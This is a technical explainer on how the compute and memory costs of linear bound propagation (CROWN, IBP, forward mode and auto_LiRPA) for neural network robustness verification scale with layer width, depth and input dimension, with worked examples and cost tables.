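# How the memory and time of linear bound propagation grow with network width and input dimension

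## What does linear bound propagation compute?

Linear bound propagation, also called LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), proves limits on the outputs of a neural network over a whole set of inputs. For each output, it finds one linear function of the input that stays below the output everywhere in the set and another that stays above it. The minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper function over the set are then valid limits on the output. The best-known form is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. The method's memory and time grow with network width and, in some forms, with input dimension, because of what it has to store while it runs.

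The networks are chains of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the input vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, and then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This function is usually ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

### The verification problem

Suppose a classifier labels an image $x_0$ correctly, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The permitted inputs form a box centred on $x_0$, written $\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon$. (With the $\ell_2$ norm, the set is a ball instead.) The network computes a score for every class, and the margin of the correct class over a rival is the correct class's score minus the rival's. If every margin is positive throughout the box, no permitted change to the image can change the label.

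*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formulates this as a minimisation problem. Subtracting one score from another is linear, so the subtraction can serve as the last layer of the network. If $f$ is the resulting function, the verifier must show that the minimum of $f(x)$ over the permitted set is above zero.

An attack can fail to find a misclassified image even when one exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small convolutional network on an image of a handwritten eight. They ran projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. The network still classified the worst image the attack produced within $\epsilon=0.1$ as an eight, but exhaustive search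 found another image in the same box that the network classified as a two.

Exact answers, by contrast, require much more computation. Finding the smallest perturbation that changes a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete. Zhang and colleagues cite a time of several hours for Reluplex, an early exact solver, to process a single example on a network of 300 neurons.

Linear bound propagation returns a number $\underline f$ that is guaranteed to be no higher than the true minimum but may be lower. If $\underline f$ is positive, the proof is done. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may have a real weakness or the bound may just be loose. Complete verifiers, which must eventually answer yes or no, then split the problem into pieces and bound each piece again, so they call the bounding routine very many times. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*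 (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes processing tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on one GPU.

A verifier runs on a finished network, so it can take a long time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) allows six hours per benchmark, or 3.6 minutes per instance for a benchmark of 100 instances. Tightness matters most in this setting, because a bound that is too loose cannot prove the property being checked.

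Certified training instead computes the bound during training. It minimises a proven upper bound on the worst loss that any permitted perturbation could cause, rather than the ordinary loss on the training examples. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way to obtain this bound, which is to compute a lower limit on every margin and use those limits in the cross-entropy loss in place of the actual margins. The trainer has to differentiate the bound with respect to the weights, and recompute it thousands of times because the weights change after each batch. A loose bound is less of a problem here than in verification, because Gowal and colleagues found that training can lead to weights for which even a crude bound is fairly tight.

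### Interval bound propagation

The crude bound in question is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries one lower and one upper number per neuron forward through the network. Take an affine layer $z'=Wz+b$ whose inputs lie between $l$ and $u$. Let $\mu=(u+l)/2$ be the centre of the box and $\delta=(u-l)/2$ its half-width. Then

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad \delta'=|W|\,\delta,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values, and the new limits are $\mu'-\delta'$ and $\mu'+\delta'$. ReLU never decreases, so its limits are simply $\max(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

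Each of these steps gives the exact range of each neuron over the box it starts from. However, the box contains only a separate interval for each neuron, so it doesn't show whether any one input can push two neurons up together. Because $|W|$ drops the signs of the weights, contributions that would cancel for every actual input add up instead.

Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this loss at the last layer. They multiply the margin vector into the last weight matrix before applying interval arithmetic, instead of bounding the two scores separately and subtracting, so whatever the scores have in common cancels. Linear bound propagation does this kind of merging through every layer. The ReLU between layers makes this difficult because a matrix cannot be multiplied through a nonlinear function.

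### Straight lines around a ReLU

The way round it is a relaxation: a pair of straight lines that enclose the nonlinear function over a known interval. Affine layers need none, because they are linear already. For a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$ there are three cases:

- **Inactive** ($u\le 0$). The output is always 0, and both lines are 0.
- **Active** ($l\ge 0$). The output equals the input, and both lines are $z$.
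- **Unstable** ($l<0<u$). The bend lies inside the interval. The upper line runs from the point $(l,0)$ to the point $(u,u)$, which makes it $\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l)$. The lower line is $\alpha z$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

Only unstable neurons introduce error. Their upper line is the tightest possible because ReLU is convex, so any line that stays above it on the interval also stays above this one. The lower line $\alpha z$ can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The area between it and the ReLU is $\tfrac12\left(\alpha l^2+(1-\alpha)u^2\right)$, which is smallest at $\alpha=1$ when $u$ exceeds $|l|$ and at $\alpha=0$ otherwise. Zhang and colleagues adopted that rule. A later variant, alpha-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so the bound remains valid even if stopping the tuning early leaves it looser.

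IBP is the case where both lines are horizontal, at heights 0 and $u$. The sloping upper line lies below $u$ everywhere except at the right-hand end, so a relaxation with $\alpha=0$ is provably tighter than IBP, as Xu and colleagues note. For smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, the bounding lines are tangents and chords.

### One backward pass

CROWN starts at the quantity to be bounded and substitutes backward until only the input remains. What it carries along is the coefficient matrix $A$, with one row per quantity and one column per neuron of the layer it has reached, together with a constant $c$ for each row. For a lower bound, the following inequality holds at every stage and for every permitted input:

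$$\text{quantity}\;\ge\;A\cdot(\text{values at this layer})+c.$$

The pass goes as follows.

1. **Start.** To bound the scores themselves, set $A$ to the identity matrix, since each score equals itself. To bound margins, use a matrix whose rows each have $+1$ in the column of the correct class and $-1$ in the column of one rival.
2. **Affine layer.** Replace each value by its formula $Wh+b$, where $h$ is the output of the layer before. The matrix $A$ becomes $AW$, and $c$ grows by $Ab$. This step loses nothing.
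3. **ReLU layer.** Look at the sign of each coefficient. Where it is positive, put the lower line in place of the ReLU. Where it is negative, put in the upper line, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number turns it round. Multiply the coefficient by the slope of the chosen line and add the matching multiple of the intercept to $c$.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the columns of $A$ stand for the coordinates of the input.
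5. **Concretize.** Replace the linear function by its worst value over the permitted set.

An upper bound comes out of the same procedure with the two lines exchanged, and needs a matrix of its own.

Concretization has a closed formula when the permitted set is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm. For a row $a$ of the final matrix,

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le\epsilon}\left(a\cdot x+c\right)=a\cdot x_0-\epsilon\,\|a\|_q+c,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

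The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. For the pixel box, $p$ is infinite and $q$ is 1. Every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the function, so the total drop is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Other input sets only need a different way to minimise a linear function. For example, Xu and colleagues bound a text classifier's output when words are replaced by synonyms, and use dynamic programming to concretize.

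A backward bounding pass resembles the backpropagation of gradients. Backpropagation in training starts from a single number, the loss, whereas the bounding pass carries a row of coefficients for every quantity being bounded. Each row takes roughly as much computation as one backpropagation. The signs of the coefficients differ from row to row, so two rows may need different lines for the same neuron.

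### Why the hidden neurons come first

Step 3 requires $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, because they determine which neurons are unstable and the upper line for each unstable one. These intermediate bounds must be computed before the pass from the output begins.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact limits on each neuron's input in the first hidden layer, because a single affine map separates that layer from the network's input. For each later hidden layer, full CROWN runs a separate backward pass that treats the layer as the output and uses the bounding lines already fixed for all earlier layers. Every hidden neuron therefore gets a row in some coefficient matrix, whereas the final answer needs only one row per class.

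This choice is optional, because any valid intermediate bounds keep the final result valid. IBP can supply them with little computation, but the final bounds are looser because IBP's wider intervals make more neurons unstable and raise the upper line over neurons that were already unstable.

Forward mode is another option for both the intermediate bounds and the output bounds. For every neuron, it stores two linear functions of the input, one a lower bound and the other an upper bound, and computes them layer by layer from input to output. The memory and time it needs grow with the number of input dimensions.

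### A worked example

Xu and colleagues give a network small enough to bound by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, one output and no biases. With $a_i=\max(0,z_i)$, it computes

$$z_1=2x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=-3x_1+4x_2,$$
$$z_3=4a_1-2a_2,\qquad z_4=2a_1+a_2,$$
$$y=-2a_3+a_4.$$

The clean input is $(0,1)$ and each coordinate may move by 2, so $x_1$ lies in $[-2,2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,3]$.

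For the first layer, IBP gives $z_1\in[-5,7]$ and $z_2\in[-10,18]$. After ReLU, the ranges are $[0,7]$ and $[0,18]$. The second layer gives $z_3\in[-36,28]$ and $z_4\in[0,32]$, so the output lies in $[-56,32]$.

In the backward pass, neurons 1, 2 and 3 are unstable, and their lower lines have slope 0. Neuron 4 is active, so $a_4=z_4$. The published calculation takes its intermediate bounds from forward mode, which lowers the upper limit of $z_4$ to 24.3, but neuron 4 is still active, so the result is the same.

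Take the upper bound first. The coefficient of $a_3$ is negative, so its lower line applies, which is 0, and the term vanishes. What remains is $y\le z_4=2a_1+a_2$. Both coefficients are positive, so both neurons get their upper lines, $\frac{7}{12}(z_1+5)$ and $\frac{18}{28}(z_2+10)$. Writing $z_1$ and $z_2$ in terms of the input gives

$$y\le 0.40\,x_1+3.74\,x_2+12.26.$$

At the clean input, the right-hand side is 16. The coefficients sum to 4.14, and adding twice that sum, 8.29, gives an upper bound of 24.3.

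For the lower bound, $a_3$ gets its upper line $\frac{28}{64}(z_3+36)$. Then $-2a_3\ge-0.875z_3-31.5$, and adding $z_4$ gives

$$y\ge-1.5\,a_1+2.75\,a_2-31.5.$$

We now replace $a_1$ with its upper line because its coefficient is negative, and $a_2$ with its lower line, 0, because its coefficient is positive. This gives $y\ge-1.75x_1-0.875x_2-35.875$, and applying the dual norm gives a lower bound of $-36.75-2\times2.625=-42$.

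The network is piecewise linear, so checking the corners of the pieces also gives its exact range. The minimum is $-33$, at the input $(2,\,1.5)$, and the maximum is about 18.9, at $(6/7,\,3)$.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward mode | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward pass | −42 | 24.3 |
| Exact range | −33 | 18.9 |

The improvement in the upper limit comes entirely from $x_1$. IBP reaches 32 by setting $a_1=7$ and $a_2=18$ at once, but $a_1=7$ requires $x_1=2$ and $a_2=18$ requires $x_1=-2$. The backward pass adds the two neurons' contributions, $2.33x_1$ and $-1.93x_1$, before taking an absolute value, so they nearly cancel.

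Something similar happens to the lower limit one layer up. IBP reaches $-56$ by setting $a_3=28$ and $a_4=0$, which would require $a_1$ to be 7 and 0 at the same time. The backward pass combines $-3.5a_1$ from neuron 3 with $+2a_1$ from neuron 4 to get $-1.5a_1$. At the maximum $a_1=7$, the $+2a_1$ term adds 14, which raises the lower limit from $-56$ to $-42$.

Forward mode misses this second cancellation. It has to choose a lower function for neuron 4 before it reaches the $-2a_3$, and it chooses 0, so the $2a_1$ needed for the cancellation is lost. The backward pass requires large matrices, but they let it choose each line after the coefficient is known.

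The example also shows that the bound depends heavily on the free slopes. The lower bound used the lower line 0 for $a_2$. The least-area rule would pick slope 1 for that neuron, because its input's upper bound, 18, is farther from zero than its lower bound, $-10$. With everything else unchanged, the bound would then drop to $-66$, which is worse than plain intervals. A slope of 0.08 would raise it to $-40.7$. The least-area rule is a rule of thumb, and alpha-CROWN is designed to find better slopes such as 0.08.

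### auto_LiRPA

Early implementations each handled one kind of architecture, so researchers derived new rules for residual networks, then for recurrent networks, then for Transformers. Xu and colleagues replaced these separate derivations with a library, auto_LiRPA, that works on any computational graph built from operations it supports. A computational graph represents a function as nodes, which are elementary operations, and edges, which show which operations use the results of others. PyTorch, the software in which many researchers write their networks, already uses such graphs to compute gradients.

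For each type of operation, auto_LiRPA has a rule that moves the coefficient matrix from the operation's output to its inputs. To bound a node, it starts there and applies these rules backward through the graph. Where one result feeds several later operations, as with the skip connections of a residual network, it processes all the later operations first and adds up the coefficients propagated back from them. Xu and colleagues proved that the resulting bounds are valid for general graphs. The user writes only the forward computation. The bounds are differentiable, so the same code can be used for certified training. According to its documentation, the library now supports IBP, forward and backward mode, mixtures of these, tuned slopes, and the extra constraints that arise when a complete verifier splits a problem.

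In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) call auto_LiRPA the most widely used implementation of alpha-CROWN. It is the core of alpha,beta-CROWN, the verifier that Ladner and colleagues list in first place in the 2026 competition. It is also the core of SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that came ninth of thirteen.

Luna, a C++ program by LeCates and Wu, computes the same kinds of bounds as auto_LiRPA but ran faster in a test without a GPU. On 200 CIFAR-100 image problems, with 40 processor cores and a limit of 300 seconds per problem, Luna finished 170 and auto_LiRPA finished 100. Their average times were 45 and 137 seconds, and their bounds were almost equally wide. The difference in implementation therefore accounted for a factor of about three in average time on this benchmark.

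## Why does the cost rise so fast with the number of neurons?

Almost all the work in linear bound propagation is computing the coefficient matrix $A$. The number of rows in $A$ largely determines how long a pass takes, and the number of rows times the number of columns determines the memory. In full CROWN, every hidden neuron after the first layer has its own row. Widening the network therefore adds rows, lengthens each row, and enlarges the weight matrices that multiply them.

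### The cost of one row

Take a network of $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each, in which every neuron has a connection to every neuron of the layer before. An ordinary forward pass multiplies a vector of $n$ numbers by an $n\times n$ weight matrix at each layer. That takes $n^2$ multiplications per layer, so the cost of the whole pass is

$$r=mn^2.$$

The ReLUs add only $n$ operations per layer, which is too few to matter.

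A row of the coefficient matrix passes through the same weight matrices in the opposite direction. Each affine layer multiplies the row's $n$ coefficients by an $n\times n$ matrix, which again takes $n^2$ multiplications. Each ReLU layer multiplies every coefficient by the slope of its line, which takes $n$ more. The total work for a row that goes from the output to the input is therefore about $r$, the same as for backpropagating the gradient of a single number.

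Bounding $K$ outputs takes $K$ rows and therefore $O(Kr)$ time. With ten classes there are nine margins to bound, so the pass from the output takes about as long as nine backpropagations. If the intermediate bounds took no time to compute, linear bound propagation would be fast for most classifiers.

### A row for every hidden neuron

Full CROWN computes intermediate bounds with further backward passes. If these passes bound $N$ neurons in total, they carry back $N$ rows and take $O(Nr)$ time, where $r$ is the time to carry back one row. A classifier may have ten outputs and tens of thousands of hidden neurons, so nearly all of the time goes into intermediate bounds rather than output bounds.

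An ordinary forward pass also computes a value for every hidden neuron, but it takes only $r$ in total because each layer reuses the values from the layer before. CROWN reuses much less. After bounding layer 5, it keeps two numbers per neuron and the bounding lines computed from them. The pass from layer 6 must still go back through layers 5 to 1, because the signs of layer 6's coefficients may require different lines.

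Forward mode avoids these repeated trips back to the input by building the linear functions of layer 6 from those of layer 5, but it misses some cancellations, as in the worked example, so its bounds are looser than CROWN's.

For the network of $m$ equal layers, $N$ is about $mn$. Substituting this and $r=mn^2$ gives

$$Nr=(mn)(mn^2)=m^2n^3.$$

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, get the same formula by counting the loops in CROWN. Their system, PANDA, runs CROWN and then lets the owner of a network prove the resulting bound to outsiders without revealing the weights. CROWN's outer loop goes forward over the $m$ layers. For each layer, an inner loop goes back towards the input, and each of its steps multiplies two $n\times n$ matrices, which takes $n^3$ multiplications by the ordinary method.

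The formula is also close to the actual count. A pass from layer $k$ takes $k-1$ matrix products, because it crosses only the layers below. Over all layers, that adds up to $m(m-1)/2$ products, or about half of $m^2$. CROWN needs both a lower and an upper bound for each hidden neuron, which doubles the work to $m(m-1)n^3$ multiplications. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is 90 billion. An ordinary pass through the same network takes 10 million, so CROWN takes 9,000 times as many, a factor equal to the number of neurons after the first layer.

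Doubling the width multiplies $m^2n^3$ by 8, so CROWN needs 8 times as much computation, while an ordinary pass needs only 4 times as much. At ten times the width, CROWN needs 1,000 times as much computation and an ordinary pass 100 times as much.

### How well the formula fits real networks

The factor of 8 assumes that the input, hidden layers and output all grow together, but the input and output usually stay the same size when the hidden layers are widened. The largest networks that Zhong and colleagues tested classify handwritten digits and have 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. Bounding the second hidden layer takes one matrix product, and bounding the third takes two. These three products require 2.7 billion multiplications for one side of the bound and 5.4 billion for both. An ordinary pass takes 2.9 million, so CROWN does about 1,900 times as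 much arithmetic.

Doubling the width of this network's hidden layers would multiply CROWN's count by 5.6 and that of an ordinary pass by 3.4. These factors are below 8 and 4, respectively, because the products that end at the input have 784 columns regardless of the hidden width. The gap shrinks with depth, and in a ten-layer version of the network the factors would be 7.3 and 3.8.

Measured times follow the number of multiplications only loosely at this size. On a single processor core, CROWN took 0.22 seconds per image for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.44 seconds for the one with three. The time only doubled, although the number of multiplications more than tripled. Small problems like these rarely keep a processor fully busy with arithmetic, and moving matrices in and out of memory probably accounts for a good part of the 0.22 seconds. Two measurements on such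 shallow networks are also a weak test of a formula about growth.

The same experiments support counting only matrix products. Replacing ReLU with sigmoid or tanh makes each relaxation harder to find, because CROWN may have to search for the point where a tangent touches the curve. Yet the time per image rose only from 0.44 seconds to 0.47 with sigmoid and 0.46 with tanh. CROWN chooses a few thousand relaxations but does billions of multiplications, so choosing the relaxations adds little to the total time.

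For convolutional layers, $m^2n^3$ overstates the time, because each neuron connects only to a small patch of the previous layer and the layer needs far fewer than $n^2$ multiplications. The expression $O(Nr)$ still holds, provided $r$ is the amount of computation in an ordinary pass through the convolutional network. Doubling the number of channels (the separate feature maps that make up a convolutional layer) doubles both the number of neurons and the number of connections each neuron has. So $N$ doubles, $r$ quadruples, and the time still increases by a factor of 8.

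### Linear, quadratic or cubic?

Three descriptions of CROWN's cost differ because they hold different quantities fixed, but all are correct. The expression $O(Nr)$ is linear in the number of neurons. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the time as quadratic in the number of layers. The formula for equal layers is cubic in the width.

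| Held fixed | What changes | Effect on CROWN's time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost $r$ of one pass | Number $N$ of neurons to bound | Grows as $N$ |
| Width $n$ | Number of layers $m$ | Grows as $m^2$ |
| Number of layers $m$ | Width $n$ | Grows as $n^3$ |
| Total neurons $mn$ | More layers, each narrower | Falls as $1/m$ |

The linear version applies when the network, and therefore $r$, stays fixed. A verifier that bounds only half of the rows, for example, saves about half the time. Doubling the number of neurons in the network itself more than doubles the time, because the extra neurons also make every pass slower. If the network grows by adding layers, $N$ and $r$ both double, and the time quadruples. If it grows by widening the existing layers, $N$ doubles and $r$ quadruples, so the time grows eightfold.

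The last line of the table follows from writing the width as $N/m$, which turns $m^2n^3$ into $N^3/m$. Bounding ten thousand neurons therefore takes about half as much time when they are arranged as twenty layers of 500 instead of ten layers of 1,000. The bounds may be looser, however, because the deeper network passes through more relaxations, each of which can add error.

### Memory

A backward pass replaces the coefficient matrix at every step, so a verifier needs to hold only the current one. Suppose the pass started at layer $k$ and has reached layer $v$, and these layers have $n_k$ and $n_v$ neurons. The matrix then has $n_k\times n_v$ entries. Peak memory is therefore proportional to

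$$\max_{v<k}\; n_k\,n_v,$$

the largest product of two layer widths that occurs in any pass, with the input counting as layer 0. Lyu and colleagues give the same expression. In 32-bit arithmetic each entry takes 4 bytes.

Depth does not appear in this formula because the verifier can discard the matrix once a pass reaches the input and concretizes, keeping only two numbers per neuron. A network of 100 equal layers takes much longer to bound than one of 10, but its largest coefficient matrix is no bigger. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples that matrix's size. One wide layer raises the peak less than two do, because the peak is the product of the widths of two different layers.

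Several factors multiply this figure in practice. First, lower and upper bounds need separate matrices, so holding both at once doubles the memory. A program can avoid the doubling by computing one after the other, but this is usually somewhat slower.

Each image in a batch needs its own coefficient matrix, because the intermediate bounds differ from image to image, and so do the slopes of the bounding lines, which depend on them. The matrices for a batch of 100 images therefore take 100 times as much memory as the matrix for one. In ordinary training, by contrast, the images share one copy of the weights, and each adds only its own neuron values.

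Training needs additional memory, and this amount does depend on depth. Automatic differentiation computes gradients by going back over the calculation after it has finished. To find how the product $AW$ changes with the weights $W$, it needs the matrix $A$, so the trainer has to keep one such matrix for every step of every pass. There are about $m^2/2$ steps for each side of the bound, and memory grows as $m^2n^2$.

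For the network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, which would be small for image classification, one coefficient matrix takes 4 MB. Bounding a single image requires one matrix per side, or 8 MB, plus some working space. Training through all the backward passes requires keeping 45 matrices per side, or 360 MB per image and 36 GB for a batch of 100. In ordinary training, the same network's neuron values take 40 kB per image.

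PANDA also has to keep every intermediate matrix, because the program must commit cryptographically to each one to convince an outsider that the calculation was correct. Producing the proof took 102 seconds for the network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and 226 seconds for the one with three.

The time also matters during training, which repeats the whole calculation for every batch. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that linear relaxation methods slow training by up to a factor of hundreds, depending on the architecture. A slowdown that large could turn a day of training into most of a year. The figure covers several methods, so it isn't a direct measurement of $N$.

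### A layer with 65,536 neurons

Convolutional networks reach large widths with very few weights. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A convolutional layer with 64 channels at the same resolution has $64\times32\times32=65{,}536$ neurons. Suppose a network begins with two such layers, and each neuron in the second takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 positions in all 64 channels of the first.

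Of these two layers, only the second needs a backward pass, which takes 65,536 rows. After one affine step the columns stand for the neurons of the first layer, and there are 65,536 of those as well. Stored densely, meaning with every entry written out whether or not it is zero, the matrix takes

$$65{,}536\times65{,}536\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx17.2\ \text{GB}.$$

The next affine step reaches the input, where the matrix has only 3,072 columns and shrinks to 0.8 GB. Both figures are for one image and one side of the bound. Holding both sides raises the peak to 34.4 GB. The coefficient matrix can be very large even when the network has few parameters. The second layer's weights take only about 150 kB, because a convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position.

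Most entries in the 17.2 GB matrix are zero because each neuron in the second layer depends on only 576 neurons in the first. A verifier can save memory by storing only the nonzero entries, but with each further layer the pass crosses, each neuron depends on a larger patch of neurons, so fewer entries are zero.

The arithmetic for this layer is much less of an obstacle than the memory. An ordinary pass through the second convolution takes 38 million multiplications, and one through the first takes about 2 million. Doing both for 65,536 rows takes about 2.6 trillion multiplications. A GPU that performs 10 trillion per second would finish one side of the bound in about a quarter of a second, if the matrix fitted into its memory. For wide convolutional layers on a GPU, memory therefore tends to become the limit well before computing time does.

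Lyu and colleagues met this limit in practice. They report that CROWN needed more than 12 GB to bound a single CIFAR-10 image on a convolutional network of only four layers. If the program stores its matrices densely, computes the lower and upper bounds together, and keeps each old matrix until the new one is complete, it holds four matrices at the peak. By the memory formula, these pass 12 GB at about 27,000 neurons per layer when the two widest layers are equal in size.

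| Channels at 32 by 32 | Neurons per layer | One matrix | Four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16,384 | 1.1 GB | 4.3 GB |
| 32 | 32,768 | 4.3 GB | 17.2 GB |
| 64 | 65,536 | 17.2 GB | 68.7 GB |

Two layers of 32 channels at full resolution are therefore enough to exceed 12 GB, even in a four-layer network, while two layers of 16 channels are not. The measurement is thus roughly what the formula predicts for a network of ordinary width. This is only a loose check, because "more than 12 GB" is a minimum and the factor of four depends on how the program manages its memory. Regardless of that factor, the memory required quadruples from row to row as the number of channels doubles.

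Running the calculation on a CPU, which can usually use more memory than a GPU, avoids the limit but is much slower. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN again needed more than 12 GB on DM-large, a convolutional network used in several studies of certified training, and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. At that rate, computing the verified error over CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months. The evaluation program released with their paper computes verified errors with IBP, CROWN-IBP (which takes its intermediate bounds from IBP) and two other methods, but its instructions list no option for full CROWN.

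## How does the input dimension enter the cost?

The effect of the input dimension $d$ on the cost depends on the kind of network. In a fully connected network, a larger input enlarges the first weight matrix but doesn't change the size of the hidden layers. In a convolutional network, a larger image also adds neurons to the hidden layers, so the cost grows much faster than $d$.

### Fully connected networks

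Here $d$ appears only as the number of columns in the first weight matrix and in the coefficient matrix at the end of a backward pass.

If the digit classifier with 784 pixels and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons took images of 56 by 56 pixels instead of 28 by 28, $d$ would rise to 3,136. The matrix products that end at the input would take four times as many multiplications, while the product between hidden layers would take the same number. The total number of multiplications would grow by a factor of 2.8 for CROWN and 1.8 for an ordinary pass. The largest coefficient matrix would grow from 4.2 MB to 12.8 MB. So time and memory rise at most in proportion to $d$.

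A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ numbers. For an input of this size, the coefficient matrix would take 617 MB for each side of the bound. The first weight matrix would take the same amount, because it also has 1,024 rows and $d$ columns. A machine with enough memory for such a network can therefore usually also fit the coefficient matrix for at least one image.

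The weights can be a memory problem before the verifier has stored any coefficients. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the example of a single hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, whose weights take about 4 GB.

### Convolutional networks

If the architecture stays the same, doubling the height and width of the input image multiplies the number of pixels and the number of neurons in every feature map by 4, while the number of convolutional weights stays the same.

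A dense coefficient matrix between two such layers then has 4 times as many rows and 4 times as many columns, so it takes 16 times as much memory. The time of full CROWN, $O(Nr)$, also rises by a factor of 16, because there are 4 times as many rows to propagate backward and each row covers 4 times as many positions. Doubling the number of channels multiplies memory by 4 and time by 8.

The table gives the sizes for a network that begins with two convolutional layers of 64 channels at full resolution. The last three columns are for one image and one side of the bound.

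| Image side | Input dimension $d$ | Neurons per layer | Second layer to first | Second layer to input | 1,000 outputs to first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 65,536 | 17.2 GB | 0.8 GB | 0.26 GB |
| 64 | 12,288 | 262,144 | 275 GB | 12.9 GB | 1.0 GB |
| 224 | 150,528 | 3,211,264 | 41 TB | 1.9 TB | 12.8 GB |

The bottom row describes the first two layers of VGG-16, a well-known image classifier from 2014. Many later networks halve the resolution in their first layer, which divides the 41 TB by 16 but still leaves 2.6 TB. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), which tightens bound propagation with ideas from semidefinite programming, describes networks of up to 65 thousand neurons as large, but just one of VGG-16's 224 by 224 layers has 49 times as many.

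The last column shows that the output accounts for little of this memory. A backward pass from 1,000 class scores carries 1,000 rows, which take 12.8 GB at the first layer's 3.2 million neurons and fit on many GPUs. A pass from a single output takes 12.8 MB, the same amount an ordinary forward pass needs to store that layer's values. The bounds on the hidden neurons exhaust the memory, because each of the second layer's 3.2 million neurons needs its own row.

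The rows are independent, so a verifier could carry them back in blocks of 1,000 and discard each block after concretizing it. This would cut the second layer's peak memory from 41 TB to 12.8 GB but leave the amount of arithmetic unchanged. An ordinary pass through the two layers takes about 1.9 billion multiplications at this image size, so 3.2 million rows take about 6.2 quadrillion. A GPU that performs 10 trillion multiplications per second would need about ten minutes, compared with a quarter of a second at 32 by 32. Those ten minutes cover one side of the bound for one layer and one image, and passes from deeper layers cross more layers. Blocks also don't help much in training, because automatic differentiation needs the matrices again later.

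### The cost of forward mode

In forward mode, each of a neuron's two linear functions has $d$ coefficients, regardless of how many neurons there are to bound. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* documentation gives the shape of the arrays that hold these coefficients as the batch size, times the total dimension of the perturbed inputs, times the shape of the layer.

Each column of such an array describes how the bounds on a layer's neurons change with one coordinate of the input. An affine layer multiplies the column by the weight matrix, just as an ordinary pass multiplies a vector of neuron values. For a lower function, positive weights multiply the previous lower functions and negative weights multiply the previous upper functions. Each column therefore takes as much time as one ordinary pass, up to a small constant factor, and all the columns together take $O(dr)$ time.

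If another method has already supplied the intermediate bounds, a backward pass from the output is $O(Kr)$. This is much more efficient than forward mode for an ordinary image classifier, which has far fewer classes than input values. But forward mode also bounds every hidden neuron along the way, so full CROWN is a fairer comparison, and forward mode is more efficient than full CROWN whenever $d$ is smaller than $N$. At 224 by 224, $d$ is 150,528, and the second layer alone has 3.2 million neurons to bound.

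auto_LiRPA also offers a mixture in which forward mode supplies the intermediate bounds and one backward pass bounds the output. This costs $O((d+K)r)$, and it recovers some of the cancellations that forward mode misses at the end of the network. In another variant, dynamic forward mode, the program may introduce new input variables for the nonlinearities. A new variable can keep track of a relaxation's error through later layers, but every one of them adds a column.

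None of these variants changes how the running time grows with image size. Doubling the side length of the image multiplies both $d$ and $r$ by 4, so forward mode takes 16 times as long, as does full CROWN. The saving is a constant factor of about $N/d$.

### Few inputs, many outputs

Forward mode works best when $d$ is small. Suppose a network generates a 224 by 224 colour image from 100 random numbers. Forward mode needs 100 columns to bound every pixel, whereas a backward pass from the output needs 150,528 rows, not counting those needed to bound hidden neurons.

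Inputs that cannot change do not count towards $d$, because the program can add each one's coefficient times its value to the constant term instead of storing a column for it. If an attacker may alter only a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, 300 of the 150,528 input numbers can change. Storing one of the two linear functions for each of the 3.2 million neurons above would then take 3.9 GB instead of 1.9 TB. The network's weights are technically inputs to the computation too, but they do not count towards $d$ because they stay fixed during verification.

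Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) relied on this for text in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. A Transformer is a network whose self-attention layers let every position in a sentence use information from every other position. Each word enters as a vector, and the attacker may change the vectors of one or two words within a small ball. A verifier that uses only backward passes needs a matrix of coefficients for every pair of output and input positions, so the number of matrices grows with the square of the sentence length.

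The method propagates bounds forward through the self-attention layers and backward through everything else. Each backward pass stops at the nearest self-attention layer, where the program substitutes the linear functions of the perturbed words that it stored during the forward pass, so it skips all the layers below. Outside self-attention, each position depends only on itself, so the number of matrices now grows in proportion to the sentence length.

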